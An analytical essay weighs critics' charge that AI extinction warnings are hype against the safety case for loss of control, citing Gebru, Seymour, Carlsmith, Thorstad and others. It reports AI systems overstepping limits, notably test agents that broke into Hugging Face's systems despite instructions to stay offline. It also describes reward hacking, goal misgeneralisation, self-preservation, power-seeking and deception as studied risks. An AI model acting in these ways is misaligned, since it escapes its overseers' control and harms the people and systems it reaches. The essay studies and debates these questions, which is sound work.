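Hype can also come from ordinary technical vocabulary. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words such as "hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment", which have a narrow meaning for specialists and a much richer one for everyone else. They coin the term "glosslighting" for using such a word so that the public hears the rich meaning, while the speaker can claim the narrow one if challenged.

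One example LaCroix and colleagues give is "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", which introduced a method where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the model is actually "reasoning", but its title says that it is, and the word has remained in use. LaCroix and colleagues don't accuse anyone of lying. A speaker can sincerely mean one thing by a word and still predictably benefit from what the audience takes it to mean.

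Some of the critics also fail this useful test. The term "stochastic parrot" also has a narrow technical meaning, but most readers will think of a bird that repeats what it has heard, which poorly describes a system that writes a new program. A misleading name is also weak evidence about what a model can do. For example, writing out the steps helps models solve mathematical problems, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

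Another problem with calling every extinction warning criti-hype is that Turing, Wiener and Good gave theirs decades before companies sold chatbots, so they can't have been repeating a vendor's claims. The accusation fits better when someone says the danger is only a few years away, because that claim depends on what current systems can do.

### Whether a model has goals

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the writer Richard Seymour argues that a language model has no goals that could cause anything. He therefore thinks the extinction argument is flawed regardless of the evidence about AI's abilities.

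Seymour is responding to a scenario in which, roughly, a system picks up a goal during training that nobody intended. By Bostrom's argument, the system then has a reason to avoid being switched off, so it hides the goal until it is strong enough to act. Seymour replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says it is a fixed mathematical function that runs when somebody uses it, with no inner life or active existence over time.

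Seymour accepts that researchers can often predict a model's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. But in his view, such a goal is only a pattern people have observed in the outputs. It isn't a real cause, so it can't produce further goals such as self-preservation. He says the warnings confuse these observed patterns with inner causes, and that criti-hype exploits the confusion.

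People do confuse the two, but harm doesn't require inner goals. Viruses have no goals, yet they have killed millions of people. A thermostat has no inner life either, but a physical setting inside it turns on the boiler, and a faulty thermostat can let the pipes freeze.

A system can develop further goals without having an inner life. A chess program protects its queen without being told to value queens for their own sake, because it selects moves that lead to wins, and moves that lose the queen usually don't. Bostrom similarly argues that staying switched on and having more resources make success more likely in many different tasks, so a system that is good at selecting successful actions will tend to select ones that keep it running and gain it resources.

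An agent can stick to a task for hours even if its model is a fixed function that keeps nothing from one run to the next, because the persistence can come from the software around the model. That software runs the model again and again, each time feeding in what it wrote before and what happened as a result. It can also save notes for later.

Seymour allows "goal" as shorthand for the loss function, the measure of error that developers reduce during training. But they stop using it when training ends, and what remains is whatever behaviour the training produced, which may not be what they wanted. The robot that switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess is an example, and we can explain its behaviour without supposing that it wants darkness.

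Seymour's argument counts against some of the more elaborate stories. Treating a model as if it had goals may, as he says, predict its behaviour well in the circumstances researchers have tested, but it may not in very different ones. A system may pursue an aim persistently in one task and behave incoherently in the next. To conspire against humanity, it would have to act on the same aim across many tasks and many copies of itself, and hide that aim throughout. Researchers can look for this in a system's behaviour without first deciding whether the system has an inner life.

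### Rogue machines and responsible people

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, objected that this description obscured the role of researchers who had run the training without strong enough controls. He wrote that if employees of his own software company, Netlify, attacked a competitor, even unintentionally, he would find it hard to blame the server software and would expect serious legal consequences.

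Salvaggio (2026) uses his title, *The System From Nowhere*, to name this way of talking, which leaves out the people who consciously designed an AI system and treats the system as a force that emerged by itself.

In Gebru's account of the break-in, OpenAI's models did what they had been trained to do. Researchers trained them to exploit security holes, then tested them without the isolation that would have kept them off the internet. She thinks the incident showed that the company lacked basic safety practices, but the public ended up talking about a superpowerful AI that had escaped. She fears that companies will use the same excuse when a chatbot says something dangerous to a child.

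That autumn Gebru also compared the situation to a collapsed bridge. After a collapse, people want to know who designed, built and inspected the bridge, and nobody would accept that it had gone rogue.

The comparison makes a good case for holding companies responsible, but it doesn't show that explaining why a system misbehaved excuses its builder. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, killing 75 workers, a royal commission established that the lower chords near the main pier had failed because of their faulty design. It then named two engineers and blamed their errors of judgement, which it could hardly have done without first explaining the collapse.

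Safety researchers often reason in the same way. David Krueger told the news programme Democracy Now! that people should expect such break-ins, given how companies build AI and how little they understand it. He was explaining the machines' behaviour while also blaming the companies for it.

An AI agent does differ from a bridge in that it can look for weaknesses in its own safety barriers. An agent trained to find security holes may well find one in the sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, so isolation that is good enough for ordinary software may not be good enough for such an agent. But this makes the builder more responsible. Under the common law, someone who keeps a tiger has traditionally had to pay for the injuries it causes, even though the tiger acted on its own and however carefully he locked the cage.

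Public warnings might even make it harder for a company to blame the model in court. A defendant accused of negligence can argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, but a company that has spent years warning that AI could escape human control would have difficulty making that argument.

Talk of rogue models can lead legislators to discuss hypothetical machines instead of enforcing existing laws against companies. Gebru worries most about this effect.

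### Whom the warnings serve

Critics also have to explain why people would build a machine they think might kill everyone. Gebru and Torres sought an answer in the futurist movements to which they trace AI safety. Their 2024 paper grouped seven of these under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that the same people kept turning up in several of the movements, and that listing every connection each time had become unmanageable.

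On this account, the movements took from eugenics the ambition to improve or replace humanity, and artificial general intelligence is the latest means to that end. The promised utopia and the threatened extinction are parts of the same belief. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru described the resulting message as the claim that the machine god will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. This gives a company that sees itself as the good guys a reason to develop AI faster.

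Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do and in what conditions. A system that is supposed to do everything has no such description, so nobody can test it properly. They conclude that people should build systems with a defined purpose. Many safety researchers would accept much of this argument.

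The companies could benefit financially from the warnings. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, writes that awe at AI's power attracts funding, and that predictions of apocalypse can be profitable, as weapons makers and cult leaders would know. Gebru suspects a legal advantage as well. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses the industry's leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She calls this regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

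This argument doesn't assume a conspiracy. Ball thinks the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it.

However, the claim needs to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger with their stock-market flotations approaching, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to float. Both could be true. But if warnings show self-interest both before a flotation and when a company delays one, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the accusation. Critics would make a better case by identifying which laws, investments or contracts the companies would have lost if they had kept quiet.

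### What the warnings crowd out

Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, while AI could. Ranking dangers by whether they could kill everyone puts almost every present harm, such as discrimination or polluted water, near the bottom.

Her own list of neglected subjects includes the water that data centres use, the errors of systems that she thinks companies should never have released, the use of writers' and artists' work without permission, and the effects of chatbots on children. She would add the kinds of technology that nobody discusses. She says that people who campaign to slow AI down assume there is only one road and the companies are just driving down it too fast. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks.

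The complaint rests on the assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to another, which may not be true. Houser finds the extinction talk frustrating, but also calls it good news that the scare has got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, with new bills in states and cities. Alarm about superintelligence could help or hurt people disputing an automated benefits decision, and only evidence of how politicians, funders and journalists responded can show which.

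### Which claims depend on which

Much of the charge of hype would remain even if safety researchers were right in their usual reply, which is that the systems are powerful and their own fears are sincere.

| Claim | If the systems are as capable as the warnings imply | If the people giving the warnings are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| The systems lack the abilities | Falls | Unaffected |
| Critics who repeat vendors' claims spread hype | Falls for those abilities, because the claims are true | Unaffected |
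| Talk of rogue machines hides the people responsible | Gets stronger | Unaffected |
| The warnings serve the companies | Unaffected | Survives as a claim about effects, but not about deceit |
| The warnings draw attention from present harms | May be true, but is a weaker objection | Unaffected |

Showing that the people who issue these warnings are sincere does little to weaken the critics' case, because several critics already accept it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. Biilmann goes further and calls it disingenuous to dismiss the fears as a scheme for capturing regulators, yet he makes the complaint about responsibility as firmly as Gebru does. An executive can be sincerely afraid, profit from saying so and still owe damages for what his company's agents did.

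Proof that AI systems are as capable as claimed would weaken the charge of hype more, since repeating a true claim isn't hype. It would also change the argument about attention, because time spent on a real danger may be worthwhile even if it draws attention away from people facing other harms, and those harms would have to be weighed against each other. Only the claim about responsibility would get stronger, because a company that knowingly builds something dangerous owes more care than one that builds something harmless.

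The critics also cannot conclude that a safety warning is weak just because a company profits from it. A firm that sells flood defences gains from every flood warning, which is a reason to get the forecast from someone else but is not evidence of how high the river will rise.

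## The case for AI safety in its own terms

Safety researchers usually answer the charge of hype by saying that their argument is conditional. If people build AI systems much more capable than humans, if those systems pursue goals, and if training doesn't reliably give them the goals their developers intended, then people could lose control of them. Showing that today's chatbots make mistakes does not refute this. But the argument doesn't establish how soon people should worry, which is the subject of most warnings that reach the newspapers.

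*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its plans for such emergencies on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because people can still regain control when doing so is only extremely costly.

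### The premises

Häggström first asks whether machines could ever greatly surpass human intelligence. Evolution produced that intelligence through a slow and crude search, and he thinks it would be bizarre if the search had found the best possible design. Engineers can copy evolution's methods and also study the brain. Häggström acknowledges that he is assuming intelligence is a way of processing information, but his argument doesn't rely on companies' claims about their products.

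The premise about goals requires only that systems select actions by their results, as a chess program does. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such systems, because customers would rather hand over a whole task than supervise each step.

The evidence that training can instil the wrong goal comes largely from small experiments. Amodei and his colleagues imagined a robot that switches off its own vision, and a simulated agent later did much the same. Researchers rewarded it for having few dry tomato plants in sight, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the brick on its end. In both cases the designers had rewarded the wrong thing, a mistake researchers call reward misspecification.

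A system can also learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes all three cases, although he rejects the conclusion that safety researchers draw from them. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap in commercial language models, which developers train to predict the next word although they want accurate and helpful answers.

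Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers, as Bostrom did, that understanding a human value doesn't guarantee sharing it. A con artist, for example, may understand honesty very well without valuing it.

### Which premises need a forecast

Häggström's only premise that mentions time is that machines able to challenge people for control are achievable in the not-too-distant future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more exact about time in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

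| Claim | Probability if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
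| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. The charge of hype applies most directly to the first claim. Someone who believed every promise about the technology and put that claim at 100% would still get only 7.9%, while a sceptic who put it at 10% would get 0.8%. Much of Carlsmith's doubt is about the later claims, and a company's sales pitch has little bearing on those.

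Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are useful mainly for showing where two people disagree.

Some preparation makes sense even without knowing when superintelligence might arrive. Nobody knows how long it will take to solve the alignment problem, and Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan. Mistakes may also be irreversible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that if superintelligence does threaten human survival, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Engineers have made most technologies safer by learning from accidents, which they could not do after an accident that ended human control. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting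 early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

How much to prepare for a danger, and what to give up to do so, does depend on when it is expected. It would be hard to justify halting an industry this year over a danger two centuries away. Coxon's fear for the end of this decade and Hubinger's estimate of 10% within ten years both depend on forecasts, as do most demands for an immediate pause. Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly level off, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

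Forecasting methods have changed too. In 2020 the leading estimate compared trends in computing power with the human brain. Häggström thinks forecasters now also have to compare the best current systems with people, especially at AI research, the ability that would set off Good's feedback loop. So claims about current models have become more important to the case for urgency. If a company has exaggerated what its model can do, or a test doesn't measure what its designers say it does, a forecast of short timelines based on that evidence is wrong to the same extent, though the argument for long-term preparation is hardly affected.

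### Would a misaligned system seize power?

Thorstad challenges Bostrom's claim that capable systems will tend to seek power. He accepts that power is useful but denies that we can infer from this what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for extinction risk depends on systems wanting power so much, and caring about people so little, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

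Thorstad also thinks the word "misaligned" hides large differences of degree. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The agent that hoarded keys was very simple, whereas language models have learned a great deal about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

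This is good evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will behave during a long task. Phillips recounts in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had explicit instructions not to go online. The agents could presumably have explained what those instructions meant. They did not try to take over the world, so the case doesn't settle the question of degree.

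Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies on counting. In a simplified version, an agent that shuts down can reach one final outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among *n* others. If we assign values to the outcomes at random, shutting down is best in only one of every *n* + 1 cases, or 10% of the time when there are nine alternatives.

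Thorstad replies that training doesn't assign values at random. In his example, he could help an old lady across the road, or rob, blackmail or murder her. There are more bad options than good ones, but this doesn't make him likely to choose a bad one. He also imagines adding a large "Dreamland" to the agent's world, which it can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as count sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose to go there. His objection succeeds against anyone who takes the theorem as a prediction about real systems. Experiments are needed to find out how training shapes values.

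But Thorstad may be asking for more than the argument requires. He wants proof that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic amounts of power, while Carlsmith's fourth claim is only that *some* misaligned agents would seek power in harmful ways. Few people want to rule the world, but the few who tried have shaped history. Whether a few power-seeking systems could succeed depends on what other AI systems, and the people using them, could do to stop them.

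### What the experiments support

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI behaviour for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory.

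Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for six properties "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. Deception had the most supporting studies, but it was often unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or following a pattern suggested by an artificial prompt. The two studies of whether systems can copy themselves and survive on their own conflicted, so they called that evidence "speculative". They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, "weakly implausible".

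These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a catastrophe. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the modest verdict is more credible than it would be from an opponent of AI safety. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. Its verdict on situational awareness already looks doubtful, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use.

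None of the 19 studies did well at showing that its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would let a system escape to see whether it could. That is fair, but safety researchers still can't count the lack of realistic evidence in their favour. They can make their case easier to check by predicting the results of less dangerous experiments.

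### Misuse is a separate danger

Much of the public argument fails to distinguish machines that escape control from people who use machines to do harm. Misuse requires neither superintelligence nor a system with its own goals. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which researchers had an AI system for designing medicines look for poisons instead. The system did as instructed and generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent.

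The remedies for misuse and loss of control can therefore conflict. A model that obeyed every user perfectly would remove one cause of lost control, but it would also obey a terrorist. Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by restricting access to the models, and governments can regulate laboratory supplies. To prevent loss of control, researchers have to find out what goals a system has acquired and whether they can still correct it.

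The hype charge also applies differently to claims about current products, such as the claim that a chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen. Researchers can test this claim by comparing novices who have the chatbot with novices who don't. Seymour's argument that language models have no goals does not refute it.

A third kind of harm, which fits neither description well, is harm from AI that no single institution is primarily responsible for creating. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell give it a separate category in *TASRA* (2023). It should interest AI ethics researchers, who have long studied how many decisions that each seem reasonable can together cause damage.

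### Switching it off, or never building it

If a machine became dangerous, people might switch it off. In what Swoboda and colleagues call the checkpoints argument, a superintelligence would have to pass several points at which people could intervene. Blake Richards and three other researchers wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, because it would depend on them for electricity, chips and maintenance until the whole economy was automated.

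Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, copy itself onto many computers and persuade people to protect it. But most of these abilities follow from their definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. A real system might be far better than people at programming but only average at persuading them, or it might need a data centre so large that nobody could hide a second copy. People could perhaps stop a system like that.

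Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. Steven Pinker's advice was "don't build one". For this to work, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, and competitors would have to hold back together. Recognising one is harder because new models sometimes show abilities that their developers did not predict. Swoboda and colleagues take the laboratories' response to the 2023 pause letter as a bad sign.

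Safety researchers disagree about what to do. By 2024, Häggström saw a growing feeling in the field that alignment research was no longer enough and that slowing the development of capabilities might also be necessary. Yudkowsky wants an international agreement to halt that development. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime.

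Other safety researchers work for the companies they fear. Carlsmith has written that he works at Anthropic. Coxon and Hubinger had much the same fear, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. People who stay often argue that someone less careful would build the technology anyway. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need access to such systems. Coxon, however, accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives.

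Both sides of this dispute can accept all six of Carlsmith's claims. They disagree about whether governments could enforce a halt and whether adding a careful company slows the race or speeds it up. If a halt is feasible, it is hard to see why anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should prefer to carry on.

### A chain of guesses

Critics often object that the argument is speculative because it depends on many claims all being true. Multiplying the probabilities of many claims does produce a low figure, as in Carlsmith's own 5% estimate. But the number of claims depends partly on how someone presents the argument, and the case for optimism can also be broken into a series of claims.

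*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive AI, and holds that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had that goal.

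Suppose each story has an even chance of coming true if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To get the risk below one in a thousand, someone would need to give each story a chance of about 82%, or be nearly certain of one of them. These figures are not measurements either, but they show that a very low estimate also needs an argument. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and similarly found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

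*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared those of optimists and pessimists to find which steps they dispute. On existential risk, an average of 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

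The sample is one interviewer's choice of guests, so it is weak evidence about AI ethics as a whole. But if the pattern is general, showing critics a more impressive model won't resolve the disagreement, because they may accept that the model is capable and still expect people to remain in charge.

### How would it kill everyone?

After Coxon's resignation, Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, wrote that he still didn't understand how AI would kill everyone and asked, "What's the mechanism?"

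Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, tried to determine whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Vermeer described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers concluded that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone if something also hunted down the isolated survivors. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

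Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. An AI would need to intend it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and keep quiet, and keep operating after society collapsed. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain, but he supports safety research.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded the country, and the Observatory admits its scenarios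 are speculative. But the Observatory is right that people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out, and Vermeer's calculations don't cover that.

Extinction might not require an intention to kill. People need breathable air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues that a sufficiently powerful system could eliminate one of these conditions as a side effect. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights and take over most work and trade. Farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, and most of the remaining people starve. In the paper's other scenarios, governments, companies, individuals or AI systems kill on purpose.

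The story's dates are not credible, since it has unionised robots joining the workforce in 2030, but it does answer Robinson's question by describing a possible mechanism. That mechanism isn't necessarily probable, because at every stage people with votes, money and armies would have to let their food supply disappear. Safety researchers would do more to persuade doubters by explaining why those people would fail to act than by devising more ways people could die.

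### Earlier prophecies of doom

People have predicted catastrophe many times before. Phillips lists fears about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, self-replicating "grey goo" made by nanotechnology, and the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Given this history and the recent hype about cryptocurrency and the metaverse, he can see why many on the left dismiss warnings from Silicon Valley.

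But Phillips thinks they have drawn the wrong moral from the story of the boy who cried wolf. The wolf is real, and people don't respond when it comes because of the earlier false alarms. He concludes that people should judge each warning on its evidence and be ready to change their minds.

His examples failed for different reasons. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before the deadline. Physicists had a good answer to the collider fear, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines that grey goo would need. Only the Y2K case resembles what safety researchers hope will happen with AI, and there is no natural experiment like the cosmic rays to reassure anyone about superintelligence.

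The record of extinction forecasts is also bound to look bad, since nobody would be left to write down a correct one. This doesn't make any particular forecast more likely to be true, and a group that repeatedly announces dates and misses them has still shown that it is bad at predicting when.

Phillips also cites warnings from people outside the industry, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey warned about risks to the banking system, not extinction. Phillips accepts this difference and argues that someone can find extinction implausible and still think advanced AI is far more dangerous than the critics of hype suggest.

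## Positions that fit neither field

Phillips is one of many people who doubt that AI will cause extinction but expect it to do serious damage. Others think an existential catastrophe is possible but don't expect it to come from a machine seizing power. Neither group belongs clearly to AI ethics or AI safety, and some of these people have worked out detailed positions.

### AI as normal technology

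Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about AI products that don't work as advertised. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform the economy over decades, and thought people could stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

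They distinguish what AI can do from how widely it is used. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives a legal example. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A firm has to train its staff and decide who is liable for the tool's mistakes, and a better model does little to speed that up.

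Progress in capabilities therefore hardly counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they corrected readers who had adopted it because GPT-5 was disappointing. They expected AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so they thought neither a poor release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. However, they made two testable predictions about capabilities. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

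Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and this doesn't seem particularly hard to them. In their view, AI does harm when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. They add that many limits on a system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion and control without alignment. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the group on one point, because the agents caused harm while OpenAI was still testing them, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, much as Gebru did, that ordinary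 isolation would have prevented the break-in. But if a leading company failed to isolate its agents, control is harder in practice than they suggested.

Some critics of the industry dislike the word "normal" for a different reason. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suspects that people have become used to false claims. She argues that calling AI the latest in a long line of technologies implies that technology inevitably moves towards progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who described how engineers in post-war America automated factories to suit corporate owners and government agencies.

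Watters is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject the idea that technology determines society's future. She has a point, though, about people's right to refuse technology. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake, but someone who supports such a ban may just think the advice is bad.

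### Resilience or restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that its economic effects had so far been ordinary but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They agreed that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can use AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it.

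Kapoor and Narayanan still oppose strict limits on who can have powerful AI. Governments could partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to control more and more, starting with open-weight models and perhaps ending with where researchers may work.

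Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When computer worms spread across the early internet, companies paid people to report security holes, improved browsers and distributed fixes faster, rather than restricting access to computers. For years, programs have searched for such holes at a scale no human can match, and defenders use them too. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. They could also ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

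Some people who favour restrictions also want more resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do. Kapoor and Narayanan rely much more heavily on resilience, and their own theory suggests why that is risky, since defences also have to spread through organisations. A hospital needs money, staff and planned downtime to repair its computers, while an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government is bad at the coordinated policymaking that resilience requires. A delay of a few months could therefore be valuable if defenders used it.

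In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. They now describe alignment as one of many defences and say resilience should become central. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which they barely discussed in 2025. In the guide, they had said that such self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence because of bottlenecks outside the technology. They still stress those bottlenecks but want early warning if AI begins to automate AI research.

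Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some bottlenecks. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly every disease, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how trials could become faster. The question is sensible, but they expect people to have time to adapt partly because institutions are slow, so the more they speed up useful applications, the less they can rely on that delay.

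### Gary Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised large language models, and he also fears the companies that sell them. After Coxon repeated his warning on television, Marcus (2026) told viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defended Coxon against false stories about his career and accepted that people at OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely share Coxon's fears. But he doubted that their technical expertise extended to how the rest of the world works.

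Marcus thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doesn't believe they are trying to take over or will be soon. Even if they were, he says, nobody has explained convincingly how they would kill everyone. He thinks the people who predict human extinction know nothing about war and underestimate humanity. He praised Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for getting people to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of how extinction would happen weak.

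Marcus worries about the harms AI already causes and the concentration of power in a few companies. He thinks a decade of extinction warnings has made those companies richer and more powerful. He includes the 2023 pause letter among the doomers' publicity successes, although he signed it.

Marcus's argument is much stronger against Coxon's date than against AI safety as a whole because, like Vermeer's calculations, it leaves out the possibility that people survive but permanently lose control. He also says nobody has demonstrated a solution to the core problem of AI safety, so if superintelligence is coming eventually, ruling out disaster by 2030 offers little reassurance about 2050.

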